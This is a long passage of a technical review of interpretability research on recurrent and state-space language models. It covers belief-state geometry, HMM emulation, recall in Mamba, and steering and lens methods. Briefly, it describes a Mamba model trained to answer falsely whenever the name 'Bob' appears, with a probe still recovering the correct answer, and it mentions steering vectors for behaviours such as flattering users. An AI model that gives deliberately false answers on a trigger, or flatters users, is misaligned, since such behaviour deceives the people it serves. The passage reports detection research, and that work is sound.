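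A language model may well find the second-largest number differently from ARC's network. That network has a single recurrent layer and a linear readout, so it has to make all its comparisons while it reads. A transformer can look back at every number when it answers, and it can spread the comparisons over many layers. It could also write out a sorted list first. The larger model might not compute leave-one-out maxima at all, in which case knowing about them wouldn't help explain it.

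ARC could reply that its claim is about methods, and that a method that can explain a language model's mechanism, whatever that mechanism is, should also be able to explain a network with 432 parameters. This is more convincing, but it assumes that the small network is easier to explain, and there are two reasons to doubt that.

Small networks may be harder to interpret, relative to their size, than larger ones. ARC's hand-built 22-neuron network is more accurate and far easier to explain than the trained 16-neuron one. A large model with spare capacity could conceivably use something closer to the hand-built design, but training is not guaranteed to find it.

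Some methods also work better on larger networks. ARC's estimates for random networks are guaranteed to beat sampling only when the layers are wide enough, presumably because the irregularities of single neurons matter less in a wide layer. A future method for trained networks might likewise work on a wide language model but fail on a network with sixteen neurons.

The two standards would also require different things of a language model. Lists of numbers with a question about the second-largest must be extremely rare in ordinary text, so an estimate of the model's average loss could ignore them and still be as accurate as sampling. Under surprise accounting, a full understanding has to cover all the structure that training selected, which would presumably include whatever the model uses for such lists. So the claim is fairly plausible for full understanding but doubtful for the more practical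 standard that ARC now concentrates on.

"Prerequisite" is therefore probably too strong, and the argument works better as a warning. If a method fails on a network with 432 parameters, we need a specific reason, such as a dependence on width, to expect it to succeed on one with billions. It would also help to know how a language model solves the task. Researchers could give one lists of ten numbers and look for running or leave-one-out maxima in its internal vectors, using the kinds of decoding and ablation used in the work on agreement. A recurrent model such as Mamba would be the most interesting choice, since it works under the same memory limit as ARC's networks.

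## Sequences from a known random process

Every list in ARC's collection has one correct answer, whereas a language model has to divide its probability among many possible tokens. An intermediate task still requires the model to predict probabilities, but replaces natural text with sequences from a random process that the researcher has defined. The researcher can then calculate the correct probability of every next symbol and work out what a perfect predictor would have to remember.

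### Hidden Markov models and belief states

The usual choice is a hidden Markov model (HMM). It is always in one of several states, which a reader of the sequence can't see. At each step it emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on its state, and then randomly stays in that state or moves to another.

An HMM might have two states and two symbols, A and B. State 1 emits A with probability 0.8, and state 2 with probability 0.3. After each symbol, the HMM stays in its state with probability 0.9. Someone who knows these rules but sees only the symbols can't be sure of the current state but can give each state a probability. These probabilities are the belief state.

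Suppose the reader starts with an even belief and sees an A. Bayes' rule weights each state by the probability it gave to that symbol, so the probability of state 1 becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727

The HMM may then switch states, so the probability that it will be in state 1 for the next symbol is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write both steps as one formula:

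η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities. The entry of T^(x) in row i and column j is the probability that an HMM in state i emits x and moves to state j. The bold **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing x. In the example, T^(A) is [0.72, 0.08; 0.03, 0.27]. Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by it gives (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by the sum, 0.55, gives (0.682, 0.318) again.

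| Symbols so far | Belief in state 1 | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| A | 0.682 | 0.641 |
| B | 0.278 | 0.439 |
| A, A | 0.781 | 0.690 |
| A, B | 0.404 | 0.502 |
| B, A | 0.505 | 0.553 |

The last two rows contain the same symbols in a different order. The beliefs differ because the HMM has had more time to change state since the older symbol, so the newer one affects the belief more.

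If the HMM never changed state, the order of the symbols wouldn't matter and a running total would be enough. Each A would add 0.98 to the log odds of state 1, and each B would subtract 1.25. A review with one fixed label is roughly like this, which helps to explain why sentiment classifiers store a total along a line. With a 10 per cent chance of switching, older evidence should count for less. Starting from equal odds, even an endless run of As can't raise the belief in state 1 above about 0.85.

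### Why an ideal predictor needs the belief state

Once the reader knows the belief state, knowing the earlier symbols does not improve predictions of future ones. The probability of any future sequence is η T^(future) **1**, where T^(future) is the product of the matrices for the future symbols, so the past affects this probability only through η. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that this formula also means contexts with nearby belief states lead to similar predictions. A researcher can therefore test whether a network has the right distances between contexts as well as the right values.

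It is less obvious that a network trained to predict only the next symbol needs the whole belief state. In the two-state example it does, because the probability of an A is 0.3 plus half the belief in state 1, so each number determines the other. But the next-symbol probability doesn't determine the belief state in a process that Shai and colleagues describe, which endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. If the only digits seen so far are "01", the next is the random digit. If they are "10", the next is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both contexts give a 50 per cent chance of a 0, but if a 0 does come, the digit after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A network that treated the two contexts alike could still predict the next digit as well as possible, but it would predict the one after much worse.

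A recurrent network can predict as well as possible only if its state contains all the information from the past that helps predict the entire future. Shai and colleagues take this mathematical result from earlier work on the theory of prediction. It applies less directly to transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens.

The result applies to perfect predictors, and it establishes what information the state must contain but not what form that information takes. One hand-built transformer predicts one of the test processes perfectly, but a linear map can't read out its belief states. Experiments must therefore determine whether training leads to a simple, readable form.

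### Belief states in transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from known HMMs. One HMM, called Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, the same shape found in networks trained on three news topics. Each symbol maps the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy inside it. Repeating this over many sequences produces a fractal, a pattern that looks similar at every scale and would be unlikely to appear by accident.

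The researchers ran the trained transformer on every possible input and fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the correct beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so a linear map can't produce the right shape from arbitrary data.

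In Mess3, as in the two-state example, beliefs and next-symbol probabilities determine each other, so the process can't be used to show that a network stores more than its next prediction. The researchers therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the transformer's internal representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol probabilities (0.31). No single layer contained the whole pattern, which was spread across all the layers.

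### Belief states in recurrent networks

Keenan Pepper reported the same geometry in recurrent networks in June 2024, in an entry for a weekend-style research contest. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) gives a fuller comparison of a plain recurrent network, a GRU, an LSTM and a transformer, trained to predict the next symbol of four processes. Each recurrent network had four layers of 64 units and read sequences of eight symbols.

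| Process | Symbols | Can a finite HMM generate it? | Numbers an ideal predictor must store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 3 | yes | 2 |
| Bloch Walk | 4 | no | 2 |
| FRDN | 2 | no | 3 |
| Moon | 3 | no | 2 |

In their version of Mess3, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. Each state emits its own symbol with probability 0.85.

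An HMM would need infinitely many states to generate any of the other three processes. The update formula still works for them with small matrices, but the entries of η are no longer probabilities of hidden states. The names in the paper's title come from physics, since a small quantum system could generate Bloch Walk and FRDN, but the networks and their training data are ordinary. These processes are useful here because they show that a predictor may need to store only two numbers even when an HMM would need infinitely many states to generate the sequence.

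Riechers and colleagues looked for the predicted geometry by fitting a linear map from the values in all four layers to the ideal vectors. They then compared the angles between contexts in the mapped data with the correct angles. For the LSTM and the transformer, R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 on Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon. The plain network and the GRU also fitted the ideal vectors much better than the controls on all four processes.

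One control was an untrained network of each kind, which fitted poorly. The other replaced the ideal vectors with the beliefs of a predictor that uses only the last three symbols. Bloch Walk has 64 possible three-symbol sequences, and each layer has 64 units, so the networks had room to store them. R² for the angles was between 0.5 and 0.88 on Mess3 and no higher than 0.56 on Bloch Walk and Moon. On Bloch Walk, the fit to the ideal vectors improved as the networks' predictions improved, while the fit to the three-symbol beliefs stayed poor.

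This is stronger evidence about what the networks store than a classifier that decodes part of speech would provide, because the theory specified the whole arrangement of contexts in advance. But a network that reads reviews has to keep information for about twenty times as long as eight symbols, and these experiments do not test whether the geometry would persist that long.

The fits also don't show how the network performs the update. The formula multiplies the old belief by a matrix that depends on the symbol, then divides by a sum. A GRU or an LSTM could approximate this with its gates, but Riechers and colleagues don't trace the calculation through the weights or report changing a stored belief to see whether the predictions change to match. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) goes further for transformers by interpreting attention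 as moving information within the belief simplex. A recurrent network should be easier to interpret in one respect, because its update, like the belief update, computes a new state from the old state and a new symbol.

Recurrent networks can also form belief states on tasks other than next-symbol prediction. *Reverse-engineering recurrent neural network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice* earlier trained recurrent networks on a task in which two hidden variables change at very different speeds. The networks encoded beliefs about both variables in a two-dimensional part of the hidden state. Belief states seem to form when a task rewards inferring something hidden from a stream of evidence.

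### Networks that generate sequences from noise

A network can also learn to imitate an HMM without inferring anything. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) studies how a network with a continuous state could switch at random between discrete modes, as an animal switches between behaviours. The networks don't predict the next symbol or take any symbols as input, not even the ones they have just produced, so they aren't recurrent language models in this report's sense.

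At each step the network receives a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution and updates its state with the same ReLU equation as ARC's networks. A readout turns the state into scores for three symbols, and a random draw based on those scores picks one. The training loss, called the Sinkhorn divergence, compares a batch of complete generated sequences with a batch from the HMM. It loosely pairs similar sequences across the two batches and measures the remaining distance, which is small when both batches follow the same distribution.

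Some of the target HMMs had two to five states in a chain and could move only between neighbouring states. Of the other two, one had three states that could all reach one another, and one had four states in a ring. In the two-state chain, state 1 emitted the first symbol 99 per cent of the time, and state 2 emitted the third symbol equally often. The HMM had a 5 per cent chance of switching states at each step. The researchers analysed networks with 150 units in detail.

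Without noise, all the trained networks settled at a single fixed point, whatever their starting state, although one might expect a stable fixed point for every HMM state. With noise, the network's state moved around a closed loop in one direction, slowly in some regions and quickly between them. The two-state case has two slow regions, one for each common symbol. Stronger noise made the loop larger.

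The fixed-point method that explained the sentiment classifiers is therefore of little use here. A researcher who used it alone would find one point and miss nearly everything the network does. Torre and colleagues instead started the network from many states and counted the steps until the most likely symbol changed. They distinguished slow "clusters" (more than 8 steps), fast transitions (under 2 steps), and "kick-zones" (in between).

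### Kick neurons

In the two-state network, six units called kick neurons start the switches. They form two groups of three, one for each direction. While the state is in a cluster, the total input to the group that would move it out is far below zero, so ReLU keeps those units off. Two larger populations, with about 70 units, accumulate the incoming noise. As one population becomes more active, it excites its own kick neurons and inhibits the opposite group. The state drifts into the kick-zone, where the kick neurons' input is close to zero and a small random push can turn them on. They then excite one another and drive the state to the other cluster.

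Once a transition has begun, noise has little effect on the network's path. When Torre and colleagues restarted the network from the same point with different noise, the paths stayed together if the point lay in a transition and spread apart if it lay in a cluster.

The noise averages zero, so it would cancel out over time in a purely linear network. Because of the ReLU, the variance of the noise can push the state in a consistent direction, which helps explain why the loop grows as the variance increases.

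To test the account, the researchers set the kick neurons to zero, and the state stayed trapped in its cluster. Cutting off the noise that reached the kick neurons through the larger populations had the same effect. Doubling either the kick neurons' activity or this noise made the state overshoot the other cluster, while the same changes to unrelated units left the switching intact. This evidence is unusually complete for a network of 150 units because it connects the weights, the path of the state and the output.

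The number of slow regions doesn't reliably indicate the number of HMM states. For longer chains, the networks didn't add slow regions but changed the angle between the readout and the loop, so that the symbol probabilities varied more gradually. Networks trained on the fully connected and ring-shaped HMMs developed several loops, each linking a pair of slow regions with the same kind of circuit. All the targets were fairly symmetrical and had at most three symbols, and Torre and colleagues kept only the training runs that converged.

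It is also unclear how closely the timing of the switches matches the HMM. An HMM with a 5 per cent chance of switching at each step is just as likely to switch after one step in a state as after fifty. Torre and colleagues describe their networks' switching as "quasi-periodic", which suggests more regular intervals. This difference would barely affect several of their checks, such as how often each symbol follows another. The distance between whole sequences is a better check, and by that measure the networks came close to the HMM.

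### Predicting a sequence and imitating its source

The two-state chain shows how much the training task affects what a network must learn. A network that predicts this chain reads its symbols, and the first and third symbols each reveal the state completely. After the first symbol, an ideal predictor gives state 1 a probability of 95 per cent for the next step. If the uninformative second symbol follows, this falls to 90.5 per cent. The predictor needs little more than a fading record of the last informative symbol. It never has to generate the HMM's state switches itself, because the next informative symbol will show which state the HMM is in.

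Torre's networks have to produce the switches themselves, at random times and at the right rate, with noise as their only source of randomness. They have no symbols to learn from and no uncertainty to track. Loops and kick neurons solve the problem of generating random switches from noise, so there is no particular reason to expect them in a next-token predictor.

A language model can also generate text, but its randomness comes from sampling each token, which happens outside the network. If a model that had learned the two-state chain generated the third symbol after a run of the first, its belief would move to state 2 when it processed that symbol as input.

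Nobody seems to have trained the same architecture both ways on the same HMM, so this comparison rests partly on what the tasks require. Riechers's and Torre's networks also differ in depth, activation function and the processes they were trained on. A direct experiment would take little compute, since Torre and colleagues' networks each trained in 5 to 20 minutes on one graphics card.

### From known processes to natural text

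Shai and colleagues note that an HMM with infinitely many states can describe any source of text. Ideal belief states therefore exist for English too, but nobody can compute them, so researchers can't fit a linear map to them. These belief states would also need more dimensions than any network has, so a language model would have to store a compressed version. The theory doesn't yet specify which distinctions that version should leave out.

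One way around the problem is to prompt a model trained on natural text with sequences from a known HMM. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee et al., 2026) did this with six open models and 40 HMMs. Each prompt had 20,000 symbols, written as the letters F, Q and V. The researchers invented three of the four HMM families, so these were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. By the end, Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as an ideal predictor using only the last three to five symbols.

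The researchers then fitted linear maps from the models' internal vectors to the correct beliefs, and the best layers reached R² values from 0.83 to 0.99. These scores alone are limited evidence, because sequences in which each symbol depended on at most the previous one also gave high scores for most families. The difference between the two sets of scores is better evidence, and it appeared for most of the HMMs. For two families, the beliefs could also be predicted more accurately from the internal vectors than from the correct next-symbol probabilities, so the models must have stored more than their next prediction.

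Balcells and colleagues also replaced the stored belief at the last ten positions with a different one. The model's next prediction moved towards the one implied by the new belief, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This shows that the model uses the part of its state that stores the belief. However, next-symbol probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the change might come only from the component that determines those probabilities. Whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions is still unresolved.

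Balcells and colleagues' main example, Qwen3.5-9B, is one of the hybrids in which Zeng and colleagues studied lookup. It has both recurrent and attention layers, and Balcells and colleagues don't distinguish between them. The model could use attention to recompute its belief from earlier symbols instead of carrying it forward, and the high R² values don't show which it does.

The experiment also doesn't show what these models track when they read English. A more modest test could use natural text with one known hidden variable. For Yelp reviews, a researcher could use word counts to estimate how an ideal reader's belief about the star rating should change with each word, then look for that belief in a next-word predictor. The estimate would be rough, because words in a review aren't independent. But it would predict the hidden state's path through each review, and that path would differ noticeably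 from the path of a network that recorded only the sentiment of the latest phrase.

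## Recall and other tests on Mamba

Nobody can calculate the ideal belief states for English, so researchers who study current recurrent language models mostly use narrow test tasks. They choose some tasks, especially recalling a detail from earlier in the text, because a fixed-size state should make them hard. They borrow others from transformer research so that they can compare results.

### Recall from context

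Associative recall is a lookup task like the one Zeng and colleagues used. The model reads a list of pairs such as "A 4, B 7, C 2", followed by one of the keys, "A", and has to answer "4". The pairs are chosen at random for each prompt, so a recurrent model can't learn them during training and has to keep them in its state. It should therefore do worse as the list gets longer.

Recall also matters for ordinary prediction. After an article mentions "Marta Lindqvist", for example, a model that recalls the name can better predict "Lindqvist" after the next "Marta". *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) cites an earlier finding that recall accounts for most of the performance gap between attention-based models and gated convolutions, one family of alternatives.

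*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish et al., 2026) tried to find the exact algorithm Mamba uses for this task.

### Mamba's update in detail

A Mamba layer moves information between tokens in two ways. A short convolution first mixes each token's vector with those of the tokens just before it, by default the previous three. The layer then updates its recurrent state, a matrix with N columns. For row d of this matrix, the update is

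h_t^d = exp(Δ_t^d · A) · h_{t−1}^d + Δ_t^d · x̂_t^d · B_t

and the row's output is the single number

y_t^d = h_t^d · C_t

Here x̂_t^d is the d-th number in the convolution's output. The layer also computes the step size Δ_t^d and the vectors B_t and C_t from that output. B_t sets where in the row the layer writes, and C_t sets where it reads. A is negative, so the exponential lies between 0 and 1. With a large step size, the layer keeps less of the old state and writes more of the new input, while a step size near zero leaves the state almost unchanged.

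To isolate recall, Koren and colleagues removed the decay, the nonlinear steps and a gate that normally scales the output. This leaves

h_t = h_{t−1} + x̂_t B_tᵀ and y_t = h_t C_t

where x̂_t B_tᵀ is a table of every number in x̂_t multiplied by every number in B_t.

When this layer reads the "4" in "A 4", the convolution supplies both "4" and the "A" before it. The layer computes B_t from "A", so it adds the product of the value "4" and the key "A" to its state. When "A" comes back as a question, the layer computes C_t from it. The output is then

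Σ value · (key · query)

which is the sum of all the stored values, each multiplied by how closely its key matches the query.

### A worked example

Suppose the key vector for A is (1, 0) and the one for B is (0.6, 0.8). Let (1, 0) stand for the value 4 and (0, 1) for the value 7, so that the two output numbers are the scores for 4 and 7. After "A 4, B 7", the state is

[1, 0; 0.6, 0.8]

Multiplying the state by A's key gives (1, 0.6), which is the vector for 4 plus 0.6 times the vector for 7. The answer is still correct because 4 has the higher score. Multiplying by B's key gives (0.6, 1), so the answer is 7.

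The 0.6 comes from the overlap between the two keys, and such errors can add up. If the list also contains "C 7", and C's key is (0.6, −0.8), the second row of the state becomes (1.2, 0). Asking for A now gives (1, 1.2), and the model wrongly answers 7.

Keys at right angles to one another would not interfere, but if each key is a list of N numbers, only N keys can be at right angles, and a language model has tens of thousands of tokens. The model therefore has to give them directions that are only roughly at right angles. Koren and colleagues compare the result to a hash table, which computes a short code from each key to decide where to store its value.

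They checked whether layers trained on the task work this way. Many different sets of weights give the same circuit, so instead of comparing individual weights, they multiplied the weight matrices together into products that are the same for all these sets. The products had the predicted structure almost exactly. The stored matrix looked random, but when they translated it back into tokens, it showed the pairs from the prompt. Without the convolution, the layer failed completely.

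### How recall depends on the size of the state

When a query arrives, every pair that doesn't match adds a small error. These errors are about as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of the number of pairs. Koren and colleagues derive the approximate chance of a correct answer:

p ≈ Φ(√(N·D / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

Here D is the length of a token vector, F is the number of pairs and V is the size of the vocabulary. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The first square root compares the correct answer's score with the typical error. The second is roughly the size of the largest error among V possible tokens.

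With a vocabulary of 1,024 and token vectors of 64 numbers, the formula gives:

| N | Pairs in the prompt | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 44% |
| 8 | 16 | 81% |
| 16 | 16 | 97% |
| 16 | 32 | 81% |
| 16 | 64 | 44% |

To keep accuracy high, N·D must grow in proportion to the number of pairs, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Going from 1,000 possible tokens to 50,000 requires increasing N·D by only about 57 per cent. In trained layers with vocabularies of up to 50,000, accuracy fell somewhat faster with vocabulary size than this logarithmic relationship implies.

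Adding layers helps as much as widening the state. On a version of the task with several questions per prompt, models with one layer and a state size of N = 12, two layers and N = 6, and three layers and N = 4 all reached about 38 per cent.

The formula describes the simplified layer. Complete Mamba layers followed a curve of the same shape after the researchers fitted one constant, so the theory only partly explains them. The reported accuracies come from the best of several training runs, so they show what a layer can learn rather than what it usually learns.

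Koren and colleagues also prove that any recurrent model, however it updates its state, needs a number of bits proportional to F · log V to recall reliably. A researcher can therefore calculate in advance how much memory a recall task requires, which isn't possible for next-word prediction.

### Comparing recurrent models with transformers

Two models can recall equally well in different ways. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained seven small architectures on prompts with 32 key-value pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192. To see where each model kept the information, they changed the relevant key in the prompt, which lowered the probability of the correct answer. They then restored the original internal vector at one position, just before the second layer, and measured how much of that probability returned.

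These are the probabilities of the correct answer, in per cent, for models with vectors of 256 numbers:

| Architecture | Intact prompt | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

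In the transformer, the first layer copies the key "A" to the position of the value "4". When "A" appears again, the second layer uses that copy to find the value. This is called induction. The Based model, which alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, does the same. In Mamba, restoring the activation at the value's position has no effect, because the first layer alone has already moved the value to the position of the repeated "A".

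Arora and colleagues then found two steps inside Mamba's layers as well. The convolution links the key to its value, and the recurrent state retrieves the value. Mamba could not learn the task without a convolution or with one that covered only the current token, but covering one previous token was enough.

The details differ from those of Koren and colleagues' circuit, which combines the key and value at the value's position. In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task to any real extent, the convolution carried the key's information one token further, to the next key in the list. The simplified layer could not do this because its convolution covered only two tokens. Even a single architecture can therefore solve this simple task in more than one way.

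The importance of the convolution might also depend on keys and values always being next to each other. In sentences like "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", the two things the model has to link can be several words apart. Arora and colleagues built an artificial task with this property, called Associative Treecall, which hides the pairs in randomly generated tree structures. Mamba matched or beat all the other architectures on it. Mamba could also learn the task without the convolution, giving the correct answer a probability of 93.4 per cent, and it then used two layers, much as the transformer did.

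The tree task shows that Mamba can link a key to a value without its convolution, though models could partly guess the answers because the task has only 20 symbols and some pairings are more likely than others. A researcher who studied only neighbouring pairs would have concluded that Mamba needs the convolution to make this link.

### Recall inside a knowledge test

Bick and colleagues studied recall in models trained on general text, including the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, two Mamba models of similar size and a hybrid. They used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Recurrent models tend to do worse than transformers on MMLU, even when they do equally well on other tests of knowledge. This is likely because the model has to answer with a letter, so it must both know the answer and retrieve the letter next to it.

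The researchers removed layers from the end of Llama one at a time. Scores on other knowledge tests fell steadily, but the MMLU score held up until they removed one particular layer. They then kept the layers up to that point and cut the last two to one head each. Heads are parallel units that move information between tokens. The reduced model still scored 66.3 per cent on MMLU. When they removed the first of the two heads, its MMLU score fell to 24.4 per cent, about what guessing would give, while its score on the other knowledge tests stayed at 39.

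The first head gathers the content of each answer option at the option's last token, and the second combines these summaries to pick a letter. Bick and colleagues found the same two roles in the Mamba models, again in only a few heads. These heads could not shift focus between tokens as sharply as attention can. Replacing one of these heads with attention in a trained recurrent model improved the model's scores on retrieval and other benchmarks.

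A task's name can mislead researchers about what it tests. For example, a researcher who treats MMLU purely as a test of knowledge might look for missing facts in a recurrent model whose main problem is retrieving the letter of the answer.

### Steering and layer-by-layer decoding

When Mamba and RWKV caught up with transformers of the same size, it wasn't clear whether interpretability methods built for transformers would work on them. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated three transformer experiments on Mamba and RWKV.

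The researchers first tested steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal values. The test questions, such as whether the model would agree to a change in how it speaks, each had two possible answers. The researchers averaged the internal vectors for answers that showed a behaviour, did the same for answers that didn't, and used the difference between the two averages as the steering vector. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. For some behaviours, such as flattering the user, steering had almost no effect in either model.

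These vectors acted on the residual stream, the vector for the current token that each layer reads and adds to. Adding a vector to the recurrent state also worked. Steering both had a slightly larger effect, though less than the sum of the separate effects, probably because changes to the residual stream already reach the state. In one example, the researchers changed RWKV's state only once, just before it answered a request for a story about dogs, and it wrote the story in French.

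In the second experiment, Paulo and colleagues decoded a next-token prediction from each layer. The logit lens does this by applying the model's final readout to the residual stream at an earlier layer. The tuned lens first applies a linear map, trained to make the decoded prediction resemble the model's final one. As in transformers, the tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens, and predictions improved with every layer. In Mamba's early layers, the decoded token was often the current input token, because Mamba uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to predict the next token.

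The third experiment used a Mamba model trained to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt. A simple classifier, trained on easier prompts with "Alice" in place of "Bob", could still decode the correct answer. The best version of the classifier ranked a true statement above a false one 78 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the transformer.

These results were encouraging in 2024, but most of them concern the residual stream, the part of Mamba that most resembles a transformer. The lenses and classifiers read only that stream, so they could miss anything the model kept in its recurrent state for later. Short questions with a one-letter answer also require little long-term memory. Paulo and colleagues suggested that later work look for predictions in the state itself, and noted that they had not traced any circuits.

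### Completing names

The most popular task for tracing circuits in transformers is indirect object identification, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, a model can solve the task simply by predicting the name that isn't the subject of the last clause.

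*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons for choosing it: the answer is a single token, the names and places are easy to vary, and earlier work has already described the circuit in GPT-2 small. That model gets about 80 per cent of the sentences right.

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the task in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters, the smallest Mamba that did it well, with about 96 per cent accuracy on their templates. They worked out part of the circuit and adapted an automatic tool for finding the connections that matter. They describe this as initial evidence that circuit methods work well on Mamba.

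The task is convenient for comparing the two architectures but is an easy test of a recurrent state. Only about a dozen tokens separate "Mary" from the answer, and the model has to store only two names and which of them was repeated. Researchers can't use such a sentence to study what the model loses when its state fills up, as they could with a long list of pairs.

### Facts and six benchmarks

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a factual-recall task from earlier transformer research. The model has to fill in a missing fact, such as the capital of a country, from what it learned in training. They disrupted the parts of the model's activity that varied most with the step size Δ and measured perplexity, which rises when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer.

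| Fact | Transformer before | Transformer after | Mamba before | Mamba after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 121.3 | 79.1 | 40.2 | 231.1 |
| TV programme's original network | 77.1 | 74.4 | 44.6 | 220.4 |
| Continent | 66.1 | 36.5 | 35.2 | 51.5 |
| Country of origin | 138.6 | 168.6 | 125.8 | 286.8 |

The reported 394 per cent rise in Mamba's perplexity applies only to facts about television networks. Across all nine types of fact, the rises range from 46 to 475 per cent and average about 198 per cent.

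Mohan and colleagues conclude that Mamba's factual predictions depend strongly on its recurrent dynamics, but the comparison with the transformer only weakly supports this. The transformer's perplexity fell for seven of the nine types, so the disruption probably missed whatever that model uses to recall facts. Disrupting random parts of Mamba would have been a useful control. The task also tests knowledge stored in the model's weights, so it could miss how the state keeps facts that appear only in the prompt.

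Their main experiment was on steering. In a Mamba with 130 million parameters, they identified layer 20 as a bottleneck and selected 668 of its 768 components, again by sensitivity to Δ. They switched these off one at a time while the model predicted general text, then multiplied the 435 most important by 5 and another 155 by 2. They used the same settings for every benchmark.

The six benchmarks cover general knowledge (TriviaQA), questions about a passage (SQuAD), questions with several steps (MuSiQue), reasoning about a text (DROP), following instructions (IFEval) and long inputs (RULER). Steering improved performance by an average of 8.27 per cent across seven recurrent and related models. On RULER, the small Mamba's accuracy rose from 84 to 92 per cent at finding a sentence hidden in a long text and from 66.7 to 76 per cent at answering questions.

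Other figures in the paper conflict. For the small Mamba, it gives an average improvement of 23.32 per cent, which is higher than the largest improvement it gives, 17.5 on IFEval. A separate table gives 72.5 per cent on IFEval both with and without steering. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but the same table shows that steering other layers, or random components of layer 20, made the model worse.

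Higher benchmark scores also reveal little about what the recurrent state contains. The number of components, 768, equals the length of the model's token vectors, while the state matrix is many times larger, so the intervention probably acts on a summary of the state or on the layer's output. A better score shows that amplifying these components helps, but it doesn't show what information they carry.

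### What the recurrent state holds

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, also borrowed their tasks from transformer research, but they decoded the recurrent state directly and read the residual stream separately. Their work shows what a method that reads only the residual stream would miss.

In one prompt, the model has to name the country north of the US state where the Space Needle is. The researchers looked for "Seattle", which the prompt never mentions but which the model might use as an intermediate step to "Canada". Other tasks, each with a known intermediate concept, involved translation, arithmetic, poetry, word association and correcting typing errors.

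Their decoder, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the state would affect the model's final vectors, averaged over many texts. It then uses the model's own readout to turn this into a ranking of words. Nobody trains it on the concepts it is supposed to find. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the correct concept ranks nearer the top. For a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, the scores were:

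| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Translation | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state gave better results on every task, so the decoding methods of 2024 probably missed a lot. In the Space Needle prompt, "Seattle" ranked first in one layer's state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the question. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model read "its northern border". But in a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end and never reached the top 100 in the state.

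The researchers also gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words ranked among the lens's top five at any layer. The average was 7.5 for Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2, compared with 2.1 for the transformer Pythia. These counts don't measure total memory, because the lens can miss words stored in another form, and in Pythia it didn't read the record of earlier tokens that attention uses.

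### Readable and usable concepts

Wang and Reid edited these concepts to test whether the models use them. In the simplest test, they replaced one concept with another, such as Canada with Brazil, and checked whether "Brazil" entered the model's top five predictions. Swapping the two concepts in both the state and the residual stream worked in 114 of 335 trials on Mamba-2. A stronger method, which always pushed towards the new concept, worked in 333.

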